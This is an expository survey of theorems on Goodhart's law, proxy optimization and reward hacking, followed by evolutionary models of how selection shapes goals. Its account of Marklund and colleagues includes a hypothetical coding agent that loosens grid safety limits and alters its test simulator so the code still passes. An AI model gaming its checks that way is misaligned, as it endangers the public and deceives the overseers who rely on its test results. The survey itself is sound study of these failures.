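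The theorems below take the proxy as given and don't address why selection would produce an agent that pursues one. They show that the result of maximizing a proxy depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed, what the agent can trade away, and how hard the agent maximizes.

### Four mechanisms

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided the causes of the Goodhart effect into four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional kind with a basketball team that drafts players by height alone. Height is imperfectly correlated with skill, so the tallest player probably isn't the best one.

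Extremal failure happens when maximizing the proxy leads outside the range in which the correlation held. Sweeter fruit may be riper and more nourishing, but pure sugar is sweeter than any fruit and isn't the most nourishing food.

In causal failure, the proxy is correlated with the target but doesn't cause it, so raising the proxy may not raise the target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, but padding an answer makes it longer without improving it.

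*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes adversarial failure as happening when someone tries to game the proxy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings.

Regressional failure is the easiest to correct, because ordinary statistics show how much to discount a high score. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate, because data from the ordinary range may not show where the relationship between the proxy and the target ends.

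### Normally distributed errors

Suppose the target and the proxy are jointly normal with correlation ρ, so that each follows a bell curve and their relationship is a straight line plus normal noise. Their mutual information is then −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits, which is 1.2 bits when ρ is 0.9.

A candidate whose proxy score is z standard deviations above average has an expected target value ρz standard deviations above average. The highest proxy score among 1,000 random candidates is typically about 3.24 standard deviations above average, so if ρ = 0.9, the candidate with that score has an expected target value about 0.9 × 3.24 = 2.92 standard deviations above average. Selecting by the target directly would give about 3.24, so selecting by the proxy achieves 90 percent of the possible gain, however many candidates there are.

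If the proxy is the target plus an independent error, the winner's score still overstates its expected true value. The winner scores about 3.60 in units of the target's standard deviation, but its expected true value is 2.92, because the winner's error is usually positive. Multiplying every score by 0.81, the square of the correlation, removes the exaggeration without changing who wins.

Among the top 1 percent of candidates by proxy score, the correlation between proxy and target is only 0.54. It approaches zero as selection becomes stricter, even though the selected candidates' target values keep rising. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this the benign case and proves that it persists when the error is correlated with the target, as long as error and target are jointly normal and the target varies more than the error.

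### Heavy-tailed errors

Now suppose the scoring process has a rare fault. One candidate in 1,000, regardless of quality, gets a random score in the thousands, and the rest get the same scores as before. The mutual information barely changes, falling from 1.198 bits to 1.197. But the fault has a large effect on anyone who picks the top scorer:

| Number of candidates | Target value of the top scorer, no faults | Target value of the top scorer, with faults |
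|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| 100 | 2.26 | 2.04 |
| 1,000 | 2.92 | 1.07 |
| 10,000 | 3.47 | 0.00 |

These are expected values, in standard deviations above average. If a pool contains any faulty scores, the top scorer is always a candidate with one. Faulty scores are unrelated to quality, so that candidate is average in expectation. A pool of ten almost never contains a faulty score, but a pool of 10,000 almost always does, so picking its top scorer is no better than picking at random.

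Heavy-tailed errors have the same effect even without a distinct fault. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of a value above x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. In a power law, the standard example, doubling x divides the probability by the same factor however large x is.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes a proxy that is the sum of the target and an independent error. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the target's, then as the selection threshold rises, the expected target value of the selected candidates falls back to the population average. This happens because an extremely large sum usually comes from a huge error and an ordinary target value. If the error's tail is thinner than any exponential, as it is for a normal distribution, and the target has no upper limit, the expected target value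 instead grows without limit.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, derive how the expected target value changes as selection on the proxy gets stricter, assuming the target is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With exponentially distributed errors, the expected value rises and then levels off. With power-law errors, it rises and then falls back to its starting value, and the correlation between proxy and target among the selected candidates becomes negative.

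Among candidates who pass the threshold, score and quality are negatively correlated because worse candidates need larger errors to pass. Under a power law, the larger the error a candidate needs, the further its error exceeds that amount on average. Suppose the probability density of errors falls as 1/x^3.5 and the threshold is a score of 4. Candidates worth 1 that pass have an average score of 6, while those worth 0 average 6.67.

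With errors like these, even a very high correlation permits little selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that at a correlation of 0.99, selecting fewer than the top 14 percent can be counterproductive, and that selecting the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. If the errors are normal instead, their formula implies that a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 stays informative until the selection reaches roughly one candidate in 50 billion.

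A heavy tail isn't harmful in itself. If the target and the error both follow power laws and the target's tail is heavier, the correlation between score and target among the top scorers approaches 1, because an extreme score then almost always comes from a high target value rather than a large error.

### Errors that depend on the target

All the results for heavy tails so far assume that the error is independent of the target. Without that assumption, the outcome can be much worse than average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same small variance at every level of the target, yet stricter selection drives the expected target value toward minus infinity. In their construction, the worst candidates have the heaviest error tails, so most of the extreme scores come from those candidates.

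Dependence between the target and the error can also reverse the rule that thinner tails are safer. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the target can't go below zero, and large errors occur mostly when the target is small. Stricter selection drives the target toward zero, and faster when the error's tail is thinner. Doubling the threshold divides the expected target value by 8 if the probability of an error above x falls as 1/x³, and by 32 if it falls as 1/x⁵.

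Even errors with thin tails can ruin a proxy if they depend on the target. Kwa and colleagues consider a normally distributed target with a standard deviation of 1. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when the target is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. At a very high threshold, nearly all the candidates who pass have large errors and target values between −1 and 1, so their average target value can't rise much above 1.

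A designer can create this kind of dependence by testing a system on a model of the world that leaves out the system's own influence. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a program that recommends content to a user, whose tastes drift toward what they have already seen. The designer tests 100,000 versions of the program but underestimates the drift. Test scores correlate at 0.8 with the user's real satisfaction. The version with the best test score produces a satisfaction of 986, while another version would have produced 56,539.

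### What the proxy leaves out

So far the agent has been choosing from a fixed pool of candidates. An agent that acts on the world can also move resources, and it has a reason to take them from anything its proxy omits.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) describe the world by a list of features, such as how much happiness and beauty it contains. More of any feature is better, each has a lowest possible level, and limited resources force trade-offs. The proxy counts only some of the features. They prove that if maximizing the proxy settles on a final state, every omitted feature is at its lowest possible level in that state. Otherwise, the agent could give up a little of an omitted feature, spend the freed resources on a feature the proxy counts, and raise the proxy further.

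In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives an example with two features, x and y. The true target is x + y, neither feature can be negative, and limited resources mean that 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best possible state is x = y = 3.32, for a total of 6.64. An agent that maximizes only the proxy, x, ends at x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a total of 4.25. This lowers the total if the world started at x = y = 3, where the total was 6, but raises it if the world started at x = y = 2, where the total was 4.

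Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger result. Under a condition on the true target and the available resources, maximizing any such proxy eventually pushes the target below any given level, provided that some omitted feature can fall far enough. Neth objects that the features may not be able to fall that far, as in the example that started at x = y = 2. The condition also excludes any target with a lower limit, though proxies can clearly do harm there too.

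Neth proposes a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds if the world now has more than the minimum of some omitted feature, and every achievable state with the minimum of that feature is worse than the present. Maximizing the proxy then ends in a state worse than doing nothing. The condition holds when the world starts at x = y = 3 and fails when it starts at x = y = 2. It comes close to assuming the conclusion, but it is useful because it replaces a general fear about proxies with a factual question. Whether maximizing a proxy will do harm in the long run depends on whether any gain in the features it counts could make up for reducing an omitted feature to its minimum.

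Even a harmful proxy may be worth using for a while, or in place of an expensive measurement of the true target. In the example, maximizing the proxy gives a total 2.39 below the best possible, so measuring the target and maximizing it directly is worthwhile only if that costs less than 2.39. Neth suggests maximizing a proxy until things start getting worse, then stopping and looking for a better one. This requires knowing whether the true target is going up or down, which is difficult when the effects are delayed or hard to measure.

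### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse and colleagues study when a proxy is safe no matter how an agent maximizes it. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If the proxy and the true reward are not hackable, raising the proxy never lowers the true reward.

One example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot only decides which rooms to clean. It can score two equally valuable choices differently, but it never scores a less valuable choice above a more valuable one.

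That safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic with probability one half, and another always cleans the kitchen. The first earns 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. The second earns 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the two measures rank the policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove a general result: if all random policies are available, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions gives every policy the same value. If only a finite set of policies is available, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

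By this standard, almost every proxy in use is hackable, including the normally distributed one that achieved 90 percent of the possible gain. A proxy counts as hackable if a misleading pair of policies exists, even if an agent would never move from the better policy to the worse one.

### Why the target often rises before it falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains geometrically how an agent comes to make such a move. The paper represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy's expected reward depends on how far its point lies in that direction.

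In a two-dimensional version, the true target is distance in a direction 60 degrees west of north, and the proxy is distance north. A walker who maximizes the proxy goes 10 meters north, which is also 5 meters of progress toward the true target, and reaches a wall that runs east and slightly north. The walker follows the wall 10 meters to the east because this gains another 2 meters north. Progress on the true target is now −2.7 meters, so the walker would have done better to stay at the starting point.

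As long as the angle between the proxy's direction and the target's direction is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction increases the true target until the path reaches a boundary. Each boundary it reaches turns the path further from the proxy's direction, and the target may start to fall.

Karwowski and colleagues derive a stopping rule from this picture. If the true direction is known to be within an angle θ of the proxy's direction, the agent should stop when its proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the gain from moving straight along the proxy's direction. Below that rate, the path is more than 90 degrees from some possible true direction, so continuing could lower the true reward. For the walker, θ is 60 degrees and sin θ is 0.87. Walking north gains 1 meter per meter walked, and following the wall gains only about 0.2, so the walker should stop at the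 wall.

The experiments used small simulated worlds, such as grids and branching trees, with randomly generated rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of about 30,000 cases. That figure depends on the mix of worlds tested and counts even tiny drops, so it isn't an estimate of how often real proxies fail. The stopping rule prevented every drop, but it gave up between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the world, because it has to be safe for every true direction within the angle θ. If the real angle is larger than θ, the guarantee doesn't hold.

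### Correlation relative to a starting policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy in a way that matches how people choose one. In its example, a few self-driving cars help regulate traffic. The true reward is less total commuting time. The proxy is average speed, which is a reasonable choice because faster traffic means shorter commutes when people drive as they usually do.

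In their definition, a proxy must have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that some base policy, such as ordinary driving, produces. The proxy can be very wrong about situations that the base policy never reaches. Reward hacking occurs if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. The earlier example with 100 outcomes is a case of reward hacking if the base policy picks outcomes at random. The correlation is 0.88, and maximizing the proxy lowers the true value from an average of 50.5 to 1.

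This requirement is weaker than unhackability, and a proxy can meet it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition and proves that its method for correcting a proxy produces one that can't be hacked in this sense.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how much true reward an agent can count on if it stays close to the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²)]

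Gains are in standard deviations under the base policy. χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much the new policy changes the frequency of each state and action. It is the sum of (new frequency − old frequency)² / old frequency. The bound follows from splitting the proxy into a part that varies with the true reward and a leftover part uncorrelated with it under the base policy. A new policy can raise the average of the leftover part only by changing these frequencies, and by at most √χ² standard deviations.

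With a correlation of 0.9, a policy that gains 1 standard deviation on the proxy with a χ² of 1 must gain at least 0.63 standard deviations in true reward. With a χ² of 9, the bound for the same proxy gain is −0.34, so true reward might fall. In experiments on traffic, pandemic policy, blood sugar control and language models, penalizing changes in what the policy visits led to higher true reward than the usual penalty.

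Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains a language model to get high scores from a reward model, which is itself trained to predict human judgments. Developers usually penalize the language model for its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, the same quantity that measures bits of optimization. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail completely if the reward has a heavy tail.

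For example, suppose that under the original policy the probability of a reward above t is 1/t³. A new policy acts as before 99 percent of the time and gets rewards above 1,000 the rest of the time. This raises the average reward by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.22 bits. If the new policy instead gets rewards above a million once in 100,000 times, the average still rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only 0.0004 bits. A policy with a tiny KL divergence from the original can therefore have a much higher proxy reward, and if the extreme rewards are all due to error, none of that gain is real. The chi-squared divergence is much larger, at about 100,000 for the first new policy and 100 million for the second.

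If the errors are normal and independent of the true reward, maximizing the proxy with the usual penalty produces the same distribution of true reward as maximizing the true reward with the same penalty weight. The best policy under this penalty multiplies the original probability of each response by an exponential function of its proxy reward. Since the proxy reward is the true reward plus the error, this function splits into a separate factor for each, and the independent error factor doesn't change the distribution of true reward.

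Kwa and colleagues tested two fairly small reward models, and the scores mostly looked thin-tailed. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that maximizing a reward model's score for too long lowers true quality. Kwa and colleagues think this most likely happens because the errors aren't independent of quality.

### How many bits a safe objective needs

Marklund and colleagues relate these failures to mutual information, using I(r\*; r̂) to measure how much a proxy reward function r̂ conveys about the designer's true reward function r\*. They prove that if this quantity is below a certain minimum, a highly capable agent that maximizes r̂ must cause what they define as a catastrophe.

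In the model, r\* gives every possible outcome a score between −1 and 1. The designer conveys some information about r\*, and this fixes r̂ before the agent knows anything about its environment. The agent then learns exactly how likely each policy is to lead to each outcome, and chooses the policy that maximizes the expected value of r̂.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorant agent. The first chooses its policy with no information about the environment or the designer's wishes, and its best expected score is V₀. For instance, a humanoid robot run by an untrained network falls over and lies there, doing neither good nor harm. The second understands its environment perfectly but maximizes a reward function unrelated to r\*. Its best expected score is V̄, and the standard deviation of its score is σ̄. A superintelligent robot of this kind would rearrange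 the world into something its designer would probably hate. They assume that V̄ is at least zero and have in mind cases where it is much lower than V₀.

A result is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V†, which can be anywhere from V̄ + σ̄/2 to V₀. To stay at or above this threshold, the proxy must satisfy

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins that land heads with the probabilities shown. The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over possible environments. The highest attainability of any outcome is p.

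Suppose V† is 0.5 and V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001. Then D is about 4 bits. If some outcome is always attainable, the minimum is 4 bits. If no outcome has an attainability above one in a million, the minimum is 4 million bits, or about half a megabyte.

Attainability matters because the designer doesn't know which outcomes will be possible. The agent in effect goes down the proxy's ranking until it reaches an outcome it can bring about. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, roughly the top million in the ranking have to be good, and getting each one right takes information.

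Marklund and colleagues apply this to a coding agent that maintains the software for an electrical grid. Its proxy rewards fewer outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and modifies the simulator so the code still passes. A designer who foresaw this could forbid it, but there are too many possible failures to list. They estimate that describing one safe outcome in full might take terabytes, and that a safe proxy would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

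### Testing the assumptions

The estimate for the coding agent depends heavily on the assumption that each outcome's true reward is independent of the others'. D reflects how rare safe outcomes are, not how long it takes to describe one. If one outcome in a million is safe, picking out a safe one takes only 20 bits. The figure reaches terabytes if we count every conceivable sequence of log entries as an outcome, since almost all of them are gibberish. A designer could exclude the gibberish with one short rule if the agent could generalize from it, but the independence assumption rules out generalizing.

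Marklund and colleagues address this with a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known groups and every outcome in a group has the same reward. The same bound holds, where p is now the attainability of the most attainable *group*. They argue that p could still be tiny. Their argument assumes that the environment is deterministic and that all outcomes in a group have the same attainability in any given environment, so the agent can bring about either all of them or none.

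This seems unlikely for the groups that people care about. "The lights stay on" covers a huge number of detailed histories, and an agent might be unable to produce most of them and still be nearly certain to produce one. That group's attainability would be close to 1, and the minimum in the numerical example would fall back to about 4 bits. The theorem would still hold, but it would no longer show that a safe objective is out of reach. It is an open question whether human preferences divide the world into a few broad groups or into many small ones with unrelated values.

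The theorem also covers only objectives that are fixed in advance and depend solely on outcomes. If a designer could watch the agent and correct it, or if the agent asked when it was unsure, the designer wouldn't need to specify the full objective before learning about the environment. The theorem also doesn't cover an agent rewarded for acting as a person would, whatever the result, or a trained system with frozen weights, unless that system maximizes an objective that depends on outcomes. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge these limits and leave the conditions under which such systems are safe to future work.

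Lastly, the bound gives a necessary but not sufficient amount of information. The proxy −r\* meets any such minimum, yet maximizing it leads to the worst possible result.

### Why limited capability can make a poor proxy useful

Marklund and colleagues prove a more encouraging result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. For any limit above zero on the number of bits the designer can convey, some proxy within that limit lets an agent do better than V₀, provided that the agent maximizes it gently enough. The agent starts by choosing at random among the best uninformed policies and incurs a penalty for diverging from that random choice. The result requires only that some of these policies might actually be better than others.

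As the agent begins to shift probability toward policies that score well on the proxy, the true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy and true reward across the starting policies. If the two are positively correlated at the start, this rate is positive, so a small enough step is guaranteed to increase the true reward, for the same reason that the walker's first steps north helped. The correlation alone doesn't determine how large a step is safe.

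Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that strongly optimizing a proxy plausibly harms the target by default, that nobody can tell in advance when the harm will begin, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need to limit optimization. The proofs don't establish that harm is the default. Some theorems describe proxies that become harmful and others describe proxies that remain useful, but none shows which kind is more common.

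Their claim about the breaking point is stronger. Every guarantee above depends on some fact about the proxy's errors, such as the largest possible angle, the correlation under the base policy, or the weight of the tail. Ordinary testing may not reveal these facts. In the example of the faulty scores, a designer who checked 500 candidates would have a 61 percent chance of finding no fault. The designer would then measure a correlation of about 0.9, and might use the proxy to try to choose the best of 10,000 candidates and get an average one.

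## Models of which goals a selection process installs

The theorems about proxies assume an agent that already pursues one and leave open how it came to have that goal. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides gave the best-known answer for living things, which is that organisms are adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers. An adaptation is a trait that past selection favored, such as a taste for sugar. An animal has the taste because ancestors with it left more descendants, but it doesn't need to represent descendants to act on the taste, and it keeps eating sugar whether or not sugar still has that effect.

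An agent that executes adaptations can still be optimizing. A chess program only executes instructions, yet it steers toward wins from a huge range of positions. An animal that goes around fences to reach sugar is also optimizing, but for sweetness rather than fitness. It is therefore useful to ask which variable an agent ends up steering, and several mathematical models address this question.

### What selection responds to

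In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average of any trait changes over one round of selection. Let s be the amount of the trait in an individual, and let w be the individual's relative fitness, its number of offspring divided by the population average. Then

change in average s = Cov(w, s) + E[w Δs]

The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more offspring. Δs is the difference between offspring and parent, so the last term is zero if offspring copy their parents exactly.

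In the proof, each individual counts toward the next generation in proportion to its number of offspring, so the new average is E[w(s + Δs)]. Subtracting the old average leaves E[ws] − E[s] + E[w Δs]. Because w averages 1, E[ws] − E[s] is the covariance of w and s.

Suppose half of a population pursues sweetness, and the other half pursues nourishment and uses sweetness as a clue to it. In the ancestral world, both halves eat the same foods and leave equally many offspring. The covariance between pursuing nourishment and fitness is zero, so selection does not change the mixture. Now suppose the brain tissue needed to pursue nourishment reduces the number of offspring by 2 percent. The nourishment-seekers' share falls from 50 to 49.5 percent in one generation and to about 12 percent after 100. They can spread only if sweetness is sometimes misleading, another clue shows when it is, and using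 that clue adds enough offspring to outweigh the 2 percent loss.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derive the same equation for reinforcement learning on language models. The population is the set of possible prompts and answers, and w is an answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. They call the rise or fall of a trait "hitchhiking" when the reward doesn't target the trait but the trait covaries with whatever training strengthens.

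To test this, they trained a small language model on arithmetic questions with four options and a hint. They rewarded correct answers regardless of the hint. In different runs, the hints were right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time. After 100 updates, they gave each model 512 questions with two different wrong hints and checked whether its answer followed the hint. Models trained on hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. For models trained with less accurate hints or none, changing the hint had almost no effect.

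A model that did the arithmetic could have scored 100 percent, while copying hints that are right half the time scores only 50. Copying still spread because the covariance depends on the answers a model already gives, not on the best answers it could give. The amount of information in the hints did not decide the result either. If wrong hints fall evenly on the three wrong options, a hint that is right half the time carries 0.21 bits about the answer, and one that is right 10 percent of the time carries 0.10 bits, mostly by showing which option is probably wrong. Copying the hint beats guessing only in the first case.

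The equation's estimate of how much copying would increase came within 0.033 of the measured change. Because the equation is an identity, this mainly shows that sampling can estimate its terms. Soubki and colleagues describe it as a method of accounting, not forecasting, because the covariance changes during training. In another of their experiments, a model's internal features that correlated with reward at the start mostly grew stronger, but they leveled off after three to five of the 20 updates while the model's accuracy kept improving.

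A trait that never appears has no covariance with anything, so selection can't make it more common. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports a related effect in games where a familiar tool, a key, usually works but switching to a hammer is sometimes better. When models tried the switch often enough, training moved them toward the better choice and closed 74 to 95 percent of the reward gap between the original model and the best possible policy. When they rarely tried it, training kept reinforcing use of the key and cut the already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* shows similar rich-get-richer dynamics, in which a model's starting point shapes what training later strengthens.

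### Why evolved preferences attach to acts

The Price equation doesn't explain why a proxy would do better than the true target. In *Information, evolution and utility*, Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) argue that an animal that wanted only descendants, and understood how to get them, would be hard to beat. They attribute people's desires for food and sex to the lack of that understanding.

In their model, an agent faces a single situation and either accepts or rejects an option. The agent succeeds with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. Success could mean surviving long enough to reproduce, and the option could be food that is risky to reach. Both probabilities vary between situations, and the agent sees a noisy signal of each.

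The model's crucial restriction is that the agent turns both signals into estimates with the same rule, φ, which gives a higher estimate for a higher signal. Correct reasoning would give a reliable signal more weight than an unreliable one, but the agent isn't born knowing which signal is more reliable. Samuelson and Swinkels argue that mutation can easily make an animal slightly fonder of carrots, but can't easily give it knowledge of vitamin A. Individuals can't learn what they lack from experience either, since famine may come after many generations of plenty.

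Success gives the agent a utility of 1 and failure gives 0. The act of accepting gives an additional utility y, whatever happens next. If δ is the agent's estimate of p minus its estimate of q, the agent accepts whenever δ + y > 0. Samuelson and Swinkels assume that the true average advantage of accepting never falls as δ rises, and they prove that the value of y with the most successes satisfies

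E[p − q | δ = −y] = 0

When the agent is exactly undecided, accepting and rejecting should be equally good on average. Raising y slightly changes only the decisions in which the agent narrowly rejected the option. If accepting would have been better in those cases, agents with a slightly higher y succeed more often and spread. If rejecting was better, agents with a lower y spread.

So y = 0 is best only if an undecided agent is right to be undecided. An agent that interprets its signals without error always meets this condition and needs no desire except for success. An agent that makes mistakes could meet it by luck, if its errors cancelled at the point of indifference. Samuelson and Swinkels show that after almost any change in the probabilities or signals, the errors would no longer cancel.

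In one of their examples, p is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the agent sees it exactly. The value of q is always 1/3, but the agent's signal about it is noise, also uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The agent takes both signals at face value. With y = 0, it succeeds 50 percent of the time. The best value of y is 1/3, which raises this to 52.5 percent. An agent that knew q would succeed 55.6 percent of the time, so a simple liking for the act recovers a little under half of the loss from not knowing q.

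A different φ wouldn't help the agent with y = 0, because under any increasing rule applied to both signals, it accepts exactly when the signal about p is higher.

The utility of an act doesn't measure how valuable the act is. Courtship needs no utility of its own if an animal likes sex and knows that courtship leads to it. The agent's average error is also a poor guide to the best utility, because only close decisions matter. Suppose that when the agent estimates an option's advantage at δ, the true advantage averages 0.1 + 0.5δ. An agent whose estimate is typically 0.6 is overoptimistic, since the true average is then 0.4. Yet the best utility to add to the option, y, is 0.2, which makes the agent more likely to accept it. An option estimated at −0.2 is on average worth as much as the alternative, but the agent would reject it without the added utility.

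If the agent's estimates were less informative, so that the advantage was 0.1 + 0.05δ, the best y would be 2. The agent would then accept every time, because δ, its estimate of the difference between two probabilities, can't go below −1. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest this is why people can't choose to go without blinking for long, since they rarely have good evidence that it would be wise.

Selection can also favor a desire for something that has no effect on fitness. Suppose eating steak has the same utility whether the steak is on the table or at the end of a hunt, and that people judge the dangers of hunting better than the danger of going hungry. A utility low enough to prevent reckless hunts then makes people pass up food in front of them. In a numerical version of the model, the best solution assigns a utility of 1/8 to eating and −1/4 to leaving a visible steak uneaten. Someone with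 these preferences may avoid a steakhouse even if they know they would order the salad. Seeing an uneaten steak does them no harm, but the discomfort makes their decisions fit the quality of their information.

### Knowledge stored as a preference

Even an agent that reasons perfectly can do better with a preference for certain acts, because it may lack information that past selection has already used. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012) divides information relevant to fitness into two kinds. "Nature," meaning the accumulated result of past selection, has a signal s about whatever stays constant over evolutionary time, such as the value of fatty food. The individual has a signal t about local conditions, such as where the food is.

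Rayo and Robson compare several ways of combining the two. If individuals were born knowing s, they could just want offspring. If utility could depend on every detail of t, selection could attach it to the best act in each circumstance, and individuals would act automatically, without needing to reason. They find both cases unrealistic. For example, nobody is born knowing that a mate's immune system affects their children's health, but mates with compatible immune systems seem to smell good.

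The remaining possibility is that s shapes what individuals want, and they then use t to get as much of it as they can. Rayo and Robson prove that this can produce the same choices as full knowledge of both signals, with a utility function of the form

U = offspring + α(x, s)

Here x is the action, and the term α depends only on x and Nature's signal. The proof assumes that higher values of either signal indicate a higher state of the world, that a higher state makes more of each action worthwhile, that each action has diminishing returns, and that doing more of one action never makes another less worthwhile. Under the same assumptions, a utility function that counts only offspring almost never leads to the best choices.

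For example, suppose an animal decides how many days of food to store, and its fitness falls with the square of the error. The ancestral record points to 10 days, with a standard deviation of 5. The animal's own observations have a standard deviation of 10, so the record deserves four times as much weight. Rayo and Robson's formula for this case gives

U = offspring − 4(x − 10)²

If local signs point to 20 days, an animal with this utility stores 12, which is what someone with both pieces of information would do. An animal that wanted only offspring would store 20. The extra term reduces the mean squared error from 100 to 20.

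The term becomes harmful if the best amount moves far enough from 10 days. If it moves by d days, the animal's average squared error is 0.64d² + 4. This exceeds 100, the error of an animal that wants only offspring, once d is greater than about 12. The number 10 is information about the ancestral environment, but the animal holds it as a preference rather than a belief, so no observation can correct it.

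The theorem describes choices rather than the brain. Rayo and Robson note that utility can be divided into two terms in more than one way, because offspring also depend on the action. The theorem therefore doesn't show that animals have a separate desire for offspring.

### Too few offspring to learn from

Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, points out that an animal would have too little data to learn what increases its fitness by counting its young. Suppose a season at one feeding site produces a surviving offspring with probability 0.3, and a season at another with probability 0.2. An animal spends five seasons at each site, which may take up most of its life, and then picks the one that gave it more young, choosing at random if they are tied. It will pick the worse site 36 percent of the time.

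An animal gets feedback about food at every meal. If food intake determines how fast offspring arrive, an animal with the right preferences over food can compare the two sites much sooner. Robson argues that the preference substitutes the experience of many individuals for that of one. The chess program Deep Blue used a similar shortcut. It couldn't calculate most games to the end, so it scored positions by the remaining pieces and their arrangement, which are useful only because they predict winning.

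Samuelson and Swinkels apply similar reasoning to fear. If each crossing of a swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal snakebite, with no other warning of the danger, someone who crosses it 1,000 times has a 37 percent chance of surviving. A mushroom that kills 2 in 1,000 people who try it and makes the rest ill is twice as deadly per encounter, but 99.8 percent of those who try it survive and learn to avoid it. An inborn fear of snakes is therefore worth more than an inborn fear of mushrooms, because people can't safely learn to fear snakes from experience.

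### A critic of the economic models

Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, accept the central idea, which they call Gap Theory, that utilities make up for errors in predicting which acts increase fitness. They reject a further claim, which they attribute to the economists, that how much an animal enjoys an act is unrelated to how much the act helps it reproduce. That claim doesn't follow from Gap Theory. If animals underestimate both the benefits of good acts and the harm of bad ones, the corrections will make good acts pleasant and bad ones unpleasant. Korb and Brumley also think feelings evolved before prediction did. Animals guided only by feelings would have died out unless they enjoyed what was good for them, and there would have been no reason for this to change when prediction evolved.

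They tested this in a simulated world of 41 by 41 cells, where agents chose between two acts and passed on their utilities with small mutations. In runs where agents initially underestimated one act, its average utility reached 0.84 when utilities evolved from the start and predictions began to evolve 150 steps later, but only 0.40 when the order was reversed.

Their logical point is correct, but it doesn't seem to count against Samuelson and Swinkels, who themselves write that an act with a large expected value will tend to have a large utility. The simulation is also weak evidence. Each act's basic chance of success stays fixed throughout a run, a case that Samuelson and Swinkels set aside as trivial. Any utility high enough to produce the better choice then does equally well, so selection doesn't favor a particular value. Utilities also had 150 more steps to evolve in the runs where they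 came first. In a separate experiment that measured it directly, the correlation between utility and fitness stayed within about 0.013 of zero.

### Simulated agents with evolved or designed rewards

The same trade-off appears in agents that learn during their lives. In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures in a grid world with food and predators. Each creature inherited an evaluation network, which scored its situation and stayed fixed for life, and an action network, which learning adjusted toward higher scores. Populations that both evolved and learned lasted longer than those that did only one. Selection only had to produce a rough measure of what was good, because the creatures could learn how to get it.

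Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg (2010) searched directly for the internal reward that would give a learning agent the highest fitness. Their agent lived in a small grid with two boxes that could contain food, and its fitness was the number of time steps on which it wasn't hungry. The best rewards they found also included a bonus for opening boxes, even when the boxes stayed empty for the first half of the agent's life, because an agent that had practiced opening them was ready when food appeared. An agent that already knew how its world worked would have gained nothing from this bonus.

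### Motives that score equally well in training

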